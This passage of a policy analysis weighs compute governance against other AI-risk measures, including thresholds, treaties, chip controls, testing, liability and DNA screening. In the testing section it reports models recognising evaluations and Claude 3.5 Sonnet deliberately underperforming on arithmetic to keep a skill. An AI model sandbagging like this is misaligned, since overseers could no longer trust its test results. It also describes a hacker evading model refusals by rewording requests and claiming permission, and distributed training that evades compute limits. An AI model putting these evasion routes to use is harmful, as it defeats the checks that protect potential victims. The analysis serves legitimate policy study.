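A tax meant to prevent harm has the same problem, but a tax makes more sense as a way to raise money. Governments could collect it fairly easily, since few companies sell large amounts of computing. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a "token tax", under which AI companies would pay the government perhaps 3% of their revenue from the use of their models. The money could support people who lose their jobs, though a rate that low would hardly slow adoption.

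Economists usually advise against taxing the tools of production, because it makes everything the tools produce more expensive. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) describes an exception. In its model, taxing robots is worthwhile only until the workers who can no longer change occupation have retired. That supports a temporary tax if AI displaces many older workers, but the current American evidence mostly concerns people at the start of their careers, who can still change occupation.

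Kulveit and colleagues warn about relying on such taxes for long. The taxes would replace citizens' lost income but not their lost influence, because a government that raises most of its money from AI no longer depends on its citizens, while they depend on it for support.

A government could instead ration chips by purpose, putting hospitals ahead of hiring software, but it would have to find out what each customer does with its chips. Once it knew, it could regulate the harmful use directly, without limiting chips.

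## Could compute controls be tightened to reach these risks?

Limiting the total number of chips is the bluntest way to tighten compute rules. Governments could also lower the training thresholds, ban large training runs by treaty, make cloud providers monitor the models their customers use, or require controls inside the chips. Supporters mostly claim that these measures would delay the spread of dangerous AI rather than stop it.

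### What is a delay worth?

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021, according to *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of a 2023 paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown. More people can therefore afford any given ability, which Heim and Pilz call the access effect. The largest investors also get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). If everyone benefits equally from the savings, the largest investors stay ahead and are the first to encounter each new dangerous ability.

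This gives governments a "critical period" before other groups can train a similar model. The leading developer can warn the authorities and use its stronger model to prepare, for example by finding flaws in software before attackers do. Chip controls can lengthen this period.

A simple calculation shows by how much. If training costs fall by a factor e each year, a group that can spend S catches up with a developer that spent L after

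t = ln(L / S) / ln e

years. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year and the price of computation halves every two years, which makes e about 4.2. A group with $5 million then catches up with a $500 million model in 3.2 years. If export controls made its computing ten times as expensive, it would need another 19 months. At the fastest published rate of progress, 60-fold a year, the same controls would buy only six months.

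The formula applies only if the group trains its own model from scratch. If someone publishes or steals the weights, the delay ends at once. Open models have recently matched closed ones within months.

So the delay is worthwhile only if several conditions are met. The ability must require a lot of compute, which rules out deepfakes and much of biology. The leading developer must notice it, tell someone and keep the weights safe. People must also be able to put a defence in place in time. Software companies can often fix a flaw quickly, but Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even against a defender with a better model. For such abilities, they want governments to act early and, if necessary, restrict access to compute more tightly.

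A delay has some value even if nobody uses the extra time. If wide access to a model would lead to one disastrous attack every 20 years on average, a two-year delay would prevent a tenth of an attack on average. If that attack could start a pandemic, the delay could justify a lot of inconvenience. The same reasoning can't justify any inconvenience for voice cloning, which is already widely available.

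### Lower thresholds

Legislators could reach smaller models just by lowering compute thresholds. The table shows what lower thresholds would catch if they applied to every kind of model, including biology models, which European law may not cover. The chip counts assume H100s at 50% utilisation.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Smallest training run it would catch | Models it would newly cover | Models still below it |
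|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 780 chips for a month | Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b, Evo 2 | Llama 3 8B, Stable Diffusion |
| 10^23 | 78 chips for a month | Llama 3 8B, xTrimo | Stable Diffusion, Evo 1 |
| 10^22 | 8 chips for a month | Stable Diffusion, Evo 1 | RoseTTAFold, Tortoise |
| 10^20 | 1 chip for 56 hours | RoseTTAFold | Add-ons for one person's likeness |

A threshold of 10^24 looks defensible. It would cover several strong open models that fall below the European threshold, and few universities would have to comply, because a run of that size costs about $1.7 million at $3 per chip-hour. But it would miss the Llama model that CopyCop probably used to rewrite news. A laboratory with a single eight-chip server would cross a threshold of 10^22 in a month, so the regulator would have to review paperwork from many small laboratories. No lower threshold would separate harmful jobs from ordinary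 ones, because the two overlap in size.

Fine-tuning is even harder to catch this way. In an April 2026 survey of hardware controls, Ansari cites a judgement that the practice is too widespread for regulators to track. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold rather than lowering it. They propose 10^26, with regular reviews, because the compute behind frontier models has grown quickly.

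### A treaty limit and training across many small sites

A treaty could ban large training runs instead of just requiring tests. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but monitored. Governments would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, so that nobody could secretly assemble enough chips for a banned run.

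A developer might get round tighter controls by dividing the work among many sites, each too small to register. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates such an attempt.

With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the same point. Averaging every 19 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic between sites 19-fold, and compression can cut it another 150-fold, so an ordinary internet connection is fast enough.

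The sites pay for this in efficiency. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model than would be ideal for that much compute. Rahman represents these losses with two factors:

C_quality = C_raw × η × χ

C_raw is the number of operations the chips perform, η is the share left after losses from splitting the work, and χ is the share left after the penalty for a badly proportioned model. For a network of 34 sites, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625. The chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, but the resulting model is only as good as one from a well-designed run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in one data centre.

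| Target, after losses from splitting the work (FLOP) | Sites | Chips at each site | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-designed run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the proposed treaty limit | 2 | 16 H100 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25, the EU threshold | 34 | 16 GH200 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25, GPT-4 | 101 | 16 GH200 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 50 A100 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
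| 10^26, the California threshold | 4,706 | 16 H100 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Breaking the proposed treaty limit is easy. One unregistered site would perform roughly 8 × 10^23 operations in two years, just under the limit, so two sites are enough to exceed it. At the other end of the table, a developer would spend $3.8 billion to get a model about as good as GPT-4's training compute should produce. (Rahman thinks the last column is somewhat too harsh on moderately undersized models, because they are cheaper to run.)

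The results depend on training for up to 740 days over 100-megabit connections. Developers don't train for that long today, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake the longer one. Rahman assumes a treaty would slow progress enough to make long runs worthwhile. He says the thresholds would still be within reach in six months, but the networks in the table barely pass their targets in two years, so a six-month run would need at least four times as many chips.

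The simulation also assumes unlimited good training data and sites that always finish on time. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty limit. Rahman's efficiency estimates come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. His finding about the treaty limit is therefore much firmer than his figure for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would be about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B.

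Some countermeasures look useful. Rahman would limit each unregistered site to 1,280 GB of memory, which would raise the cost of reaching 10^25 by about half. Without that limit, a site could train a larger model by using 50 older A100 chips, which are about as fast as 16 H100s but have over three times as much memory. Hundreds of sites also need many technicians, any of whom could report the scheme for a reward. Rahman expects rewards to work well against companies but badly against governments. Monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, because each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is slower than the average American upload speed.

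Few people now have a reason to go to this trouble, because they can download a better model for free. The loophole would matter much more if governments stopped new open releases.

### Monitoring models in use

Rules could also apply to inference, when someone runs a model. In September 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and found that 15 already have a commercial basis. Providers count tokens, identify customers, filter answers, limit requests and suspend accounts.

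"Commercial basis" means only that a company sells the technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. The ratings come from providers' own documentation, and a second person checked only seven of them, agreeing on five. Ansari also assessed which users each control would stop. Of the 20 controls, 13 were adequate against a user with few resources, three against a user backed by a government, and none against a government running a model on its own servers. In that last case, 17 were useless.

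Only some of these controls act on computation. Counting tokens does, but the dating-app operation described earlier used too little computing to stand out. Filters that check the content of requests have a better chance of catching such an operation, but a government could require these filters without regulating compute.

Compute monitoring could help more when customers rent chips to run open models themselves. Kimi K3 needs dozens of chips, so many people who wanted to run it would have to rent them. The cloud provider knows who is paying, how long the chips run and how they communicate. Software has identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to avoid detection. Even perfect detection would show only that someone was running or training a model.

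Attestation could reveal which model a customer is running. The chip runs the model inside a protected area and produces a signed record of the software it loaded, so the provider could tell the original version from one without safeguards. Cloud companies already sell protected servers, and Ansari thinks providers could extend this to AI services within two or three years. It wouldn't affect someone running a model at home, since no provider is involved.

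As with the companies' own monitoring, the main drawback is the loss of privacy. Ansari compares official monitoring of individual requests to communications surveillance and considers it unsettled whether privacy law would allow it. Checking which model is running would be less intrusive than reading the conversation but would also reveal less about misuse.

### Controls built into chips

A control inside the chip could keep working after the chip is sold. Location checks are closest to being ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds puts the chip within

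d = c × t / 2

of the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years, using security hardware that the H100 already has. This could expose smuggled chips and help investigators find the sites in a hidden training network. An owner could disconnect the chips, but if the law required regular replies, a large number of silent chips would itself be suspicious.

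Other designs go further, such as a meter that would count operations and stop the chip when its allowance ran out. One proposal puts 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip, which would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits so small could resist electrical attacks. Under another proposal, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed. These controls would take years to develop and more years to reach enough chips, and most of the chips already in use would never have them.

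Another idea is to limit communication between chips outside an approved group to 1 gigabyte a second. That is 80 times faster than the connections in Rahman's simulation, so the limit wouldn't prevent distributed training.

Owners would also try to tamper with the chips. Ansari thinks good security could make cheating more expensive than compliance for most companies. A government could tamper with a chip by opening it in a specialised laboratory, but it could not plausibly do that to thousands of chips and would do better to plant a weakness at the factory. Ansari wants chips that show inspectors evidence of tampering, since no chip will be impossible to break.

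The political problem may be harder. Whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's computers, and at present that power would mostly go to the United States. A trade dispute could leave a foreign hospital unable to use its chips. Some designers suggest requiring approval from a majority of governments, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

Metering compute would not stop small-scale misuse either, because any allowance large enough for an ordinary business would let a propagandist run an 8-billion-parameter model all year.

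### Act early, or accept that the threshold will erode?

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, argues that governments should prepare these controls soon or lose the chance. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and considers five almost impossible to reverse. One is progress in training methods. Another is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

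Barnett also thinks that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, so he recommends steps that would keep a future ban possible without imposing one now. Governments would locate existing chips, require location checks on new ones, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning it. He expects the burden to be relatively small. But being pushed towards a cloud provider would be a real loss for a hospital that runs its own model to protect patient records.

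The opposing view, close to Hooker's, is that any fixed compute threshold will lose effectiveness over time no matter what governments do. Mueller, whom Ansari treats as the strongest sceptic, regards AI as ordinary distributed computing and thinks controlling it would mean controlling nearly all computing infrastructure.

Barnett largely accepts that the threshold will become less effective over time, and answers that a treaty would have to restrict research too. At threefold progress a year, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall to the proposed treaty limit in 2.1 years. If restrictions slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the rate Rahman assumes under a treaty, it would take 5.7 years.

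But gaining those extra years would require controlling research ideas as well as chips, because a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue took almost no computation to test. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which would be a severe intrusion on people who have done nothing wrong. If AI systems learn to do the research, restrictions on human researchers will achieve much less.

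Erosion is a good reason not to treat any number as permanent. It is a weaker reason to reject a control that lasts five years, provided governments know what they want to do with the five years. The cheaper preparations, such as locating chips, make sense on either view. A ban needs more support than this, because the argument about an unseen point of no return would justify one at any date. (Barnett and Rahman both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, so their papers are not independent support for a treaty.)

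### What would each extension change?

| Extension | Risks it would newly prevent or detect | Risks it would only delay | Risks it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^24 FLOP | Untested releases of mid-sized models by developers who obey the law | Wider access to the same abilities as training gets cheaper | Deepfakes, small biology models, published weights, misuse of tested models |
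| Treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP | Large training runs in declared data centres, including those that might lead to loss of control | Secret distributed training, and equally capable models trained below the limit | Fraud, disinformation and automated decisions using existing models, small military systems |
| Inference monitoring by cloud providers | Some misuse of hosted models, and altered open models on rented chips | Skilled attackers, who would need new accounts or their own hardware | Private machines, governments' own servers, harm from lawful use |
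| Controls built into chips | Smuggled new chips and hidden large clusters | Large secret projects by governments that can tamper with chips or make their own | Older chips, gaming cards, any harm that needs little computing |
| Restrictions on future open releases | None permanently | Public access to each new level of ability | Models already published, misuse of closed models |

Restrictions on open releases aren't strictly compute rules, but they would determine how much delay the other measures provide, since nobody can recall published weights. Even if a developer keeps a dangerous model private, another can train a similar one later for less money, perhaps in a country without the restriction. Someone could also steal the original, since the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. The delay would last only until the first new release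 or leak, and it would be short unless both China and the United States adopted the restrictions.

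## Which other measures reach these risks, and do they work?

A delay is more useful if someone acts during it. Data filtering, takedown laws, identity checks and weapons agreements each address one kind of harm or one kind of model, but some measures apply more widely. Governments can have models tested for dangerous abilities, regulate the companies that build them or the organisations that use them, and make someone pay for the damage. When those measures fail, governments can still help potential victims prepare and make it harder to turn a design into a weapon.

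### Testing for the ability itself

Training compute gives only a rough estimate of what a model can do. In a capability test, testers give the model tasks relevant to a particular harm, such as breaking into a simulated network, and measure how far it gets. A law could then regulate any model that scores above a certain level. A good biology test would catch a dangerous model that falls below every compute threshold, but only if someone tested that model.

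European law comes closest to basing testing duties on what a model can do, because the European Commission can designate a smaller model for its abilities. Without a designation, a developer below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to run the tests, so the duty to test still depends mostly on compute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by their dangerous abilities and keep the definition up to date. For now, California lets developers choose their own tests. ARI, an American advocacy group, complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says each of the three leading developers has weakened or found ways around its own commitments in the past two years.

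Simple tests cost little to run. AISI's set of 70 short hacking tasks allows five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 875 million tokens per model. That would cost less than $750 at the advertised price of Claude Opus 4.5, which is about $85 per 100 million tokens.

But testers can learn little about rare successes from five attempts. A model that fails all five could still have a true success rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row, costing roughly $6,400 for one task and $450,000 for all 70. Rates that low still matter when an attacker can make 1,000 attempts.

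Tests with people are slower and more expensive. The randomised trial of laboratory novices took eight weeks, and by the time the results came out, newer models had surpassed the ones it tested.

Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. This makes testing a finite task, but the results go out of date as computing gets cheaper, and a model that keeps learning after release could come to differ from the version that passed.

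Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a test result showing a dangerous property triggers the law, a developer may avoid investigating or disclosing that property. Independent testers would reduce this problem, but they need access to the model.

Models can also recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better.

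A model's ability to recognise a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In 2024 the testing company Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes got arithmetic questions wrong on purpose after reading in a document that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. Apollo had planted the document, so the experiment shows that a model can do this, but not that models often do. Fine-tuning a model to be as good as possible at the tested skill, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, probably makes it harder for the model to underperform on purpose.

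### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole. In their example, the law would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They expect five to ten firms to do frontier development in the United States. They don't settle what those firms would have to do.

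One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models compares them to banks. A regulator can approve a drug once because the pills don't change after they leave the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank starts making bad decisions. AI companies also change their systems constantly. A rule about models would miss some risks inside the company, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system or a spy who steals a new training method. It also might not cover small models that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

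Annual spending is easier to establish than training compute. A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a restarted training run counts twice, or how to count a model that keeps learning from its users. Companies could still argue about which spending counts as AI research, and the government would have to adjust the spending threshold periodically.

The state laws go less far and are, in effect, compute rules with lighter treatment for smaller firms. California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act both use a revenue test of $500 million, but it applies only to developers that have already trained a model above 10^26 operations. A company with $50 billion in revenue and no model that large has no duties under either law.

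Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a stronger version, a self-regulatory organisation similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Under the design Lawfare sets out, all frontier developers would have to follow the organisation's rules, and could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body.

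No country has yet applied this approach to AI in a pure form, so the evidence comes from other industries. Banking supervision has prevented many failures but did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Goemans and colleagues add that licences can protect large companies from competition, and that firms may treat safety as paperwork.

The biggest gap for AI is that company rules wouldn't bind the people who download a model's weights, though they could make a large developer think harder before publishing them. A $1 billion trigger would also leave out the universities and non-profit institutes that build most biology models. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept these limits, since they designed the proposal for frontier risks and don't claim it should be the only kind of AI rule.

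### Rules for particular uses

Use-based rules suit the harms from software for hiring and benefit decisions much better than compute governance does. The EU AI Act classes a system as "high-risk" if it serves certain listed purposes, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. It also covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

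The supplier of a high-risk system must assess its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to someone with the right training and authority. Whether a system is high-risk doesn't depend on its training compute, so the Dutch tax office's scoring model would probably count as high-risk. Robodebt probably wouldn't, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

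Most of these duties haven't started. The original dates were August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for products, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission argued that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready. That is a fair reason for a delay, but people rejected by an algorithm for a job or loan have to wait another 16 months for protection.

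Since July 2023, a narrower law in New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for racial and sex bias. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found only 18 audits. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does that. This discretion makes a use-based rule very hard to enforce.

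A broad definition causes the opposite problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit, insurance and other services. They argue that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advert. This is a poor example because, by their own account, the bill exempted small businesses, but a larger employer might have needed an assessment for the same reason.

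Their stronger objection is that a hospital or bank is unlikely to notice if training has made the model it uses deceptive. Use-based rules also do nothing about people who ignore the law. Auditing one hiring tool at a time won't reveal that 20 employers are rejecting the same applicants.

### Making someone pay

Liability law gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm without the government having to specify how. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so a developer that had to pay for the loss would install the safeguard. If victims can identify the responsible developer and win in only one case in ten, the developer's expected bill falls to $10,000, and the safeguard costs the developer more than it saves them.

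The EU's revised product liability directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims must show that a defect caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so most victims of voice fraud couldn't use it. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

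American victims mostly rely on ordinary state law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a 14-year-old user's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never ruled on whether the chatbot was defective.

*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a compromise proposed by Dean Ball, who later advised the White House. The government would license private bodies to write safety standards, and developers that chose to meet those standards would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The protection would give developers a reason to join, but they could choose the most lenient body. Victims might then have nobody to sue when the standards were too weak, unless the government withdrew the body's licence.

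Liability is hardest to apply to open models. Someone defamed by CopyCop, the Russian network that probably used modified versions of Meta's Llama, would struggle to find the operators or collect money from them. They could sue Meta, but Meta couldn't see how CopyCop was using the model or stop it. If courts made Meta pay anyway, its safest response would be to publish no more weights. Liability would then restrict open releases, but only by developers that a court could force to pay.

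A pandemic could cost far more than any AI company owns. Liability does little to deter damage beyond what a company can pay for, because the company would go bankrupt whether the damage was slightly more than that or ten times more. Compulsory insurance would help a little, since insurers would want to inspect the company first, but no insurer could cover the full cost of a pandemic either.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

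Someone with a design for a virus still has to make it, and most laboratories order long stretches of DNA from specialist companies rather than building them. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that suppliers screen these orders by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking the customer. They then fill, delay or refuse the order. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the design from a frontier model, an open model on a home computer or a textbook.

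Screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the United States to require it. They had an interest in a measure that burdens other companies, but many biosecurity experts signed too.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the US was voluntary before the American government published a national policy on 5 November. 王 (2026) relays an account of the policy from the journal *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA"). Researchers with federal funding will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers that check their customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last parts should apply by October 2027.

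Experts quoted by 王 welcomed the policy but found many gaps:

- It covers only researchers with federal money, and only in the United States.
- Suppliers don't have to screen sequences shorter than 50 base pairs. Kevin Esvelt of MIT fears that someone could order short pieces from several companies and join them.
- It applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers can offer to buy those back but don't have to.
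- Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter a pathogen's DNA without ordering a new sequence.
- The standards agency NIST has to do most of the work but has no guarantee of enough money.

The first gap may be the easiest to close. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the policy to all customers, and that the text to do so already exists. Bills were before the Senate and the House when ChinaTalk wrote.

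Screening also depends on every supplier taking part. If 95% of suppliers screen their orders, a careless customer will probably run into a check, but a determined one only has to find one of the other 5%. In an FBI-approved test of the voluntary system by Esvelt's group at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Suppliers abroad could also ignore American rules, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers.

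Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and member governments must approve them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. This seems plausible for large exporters but not for suppliers that sell mainly at home.

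AI can also undermine screening software, which traditionally looks for sequences that resemble known dangers. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After the researchers helped the makers fix the software, it caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been dangerous.

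A software update quickly closed most of the gap in screening, but the next design tool may open a new one. American policymakers therefore want suppliers to check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that a standard based on function was due to start on 13 October, but that the promised guidance still hadn't appeared on 2 October. Judging function is much harder than matching sequences, because even biologists often can't predict what a sequence does.

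### Preparing for harm that gets through

Some dangerous models will reach people who want to misuse them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that society should therefore prepare for the harm as well as try to control the models. The paper distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it while it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards. For voice-cloning fraud, a government could make prosecution easier, a bank could ring customers back before sending large sums, and an insurer could repay the victim. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this paper and the main defences of compute governance, so the two approaches are compatible.

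Preparation works against harm from any source. A vaccine protects people from both natural and deliberate outbreaks, which is why Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital planning alongside DNA screening. But preparation can take years, and everyone who might become a victim has to do it.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should now put more effort into securing computers than into restricting models. He describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker wasn't very skilled, and edited his own CV, with his full name and location, on a machine he was using for attacks. He told the models he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine requests and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and he got round each refusal by rewording the request.

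This case is a reason to improve basic security, because the attacks didn't need a frontier model. Uren goes too far when he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle", because restrictions that eventually fail can still give defenders a head start. The best-known attempt to use such a head start began in April 2026.

### Did early access get the flaws fixed?

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. The browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't say how many of the other flaws had been fixed.

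Anthropic also searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and which much of the internet depends on. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including 3,225 without an outside check | 5,087 |
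| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, or under 2% of all the possible flaws. The share of reported flaws they had fixed was about the same in May, at 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said the May figure was low because it was still early in the usual 90 days that maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, some fixes appear without an announcement, and volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

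Critics think even these numbers are generous. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that number as the project's total. The real total is probably higher, because Anthropic withholds the details of many flaws until a disclosure period ends, and neither count includes repairs like Mozilla's. But Anthropic hasn't fully explained the difference between the counts, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found other mismatches between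 its lists.

Many of the findings are also less serious than they first appeared. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, accepted six, all of low severity, and hadn't yet judged the other nine. This is one project, but the share accepted is much lower than the 94% that outside firms confirmed in the main programme.

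VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time.

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had yet to fix 4,458 of the reported flaws. They had fixed about 200 in the previous two months, and at that rate the rest would take more than three years, even if nobody found more. But not every report needs a fix. Defenders may also have more time than the average lag suggests, since Kimi K3 failed to turn any of the browser flaws in its test into a full attack.

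The head start has worked best where the people who found the flaws also controlled the software and had paid staff to fix it. Companies using another Anthropic tool fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source projects need money and skilled people more than longer lists of flaws. Anthropic now supports a fund that helps maintainers deal with reports, and OpenAI started a similar project with the security firm Trail of Bits in June. A patch protects only the users who install it, and a hospital may run unpatched equipment for years.
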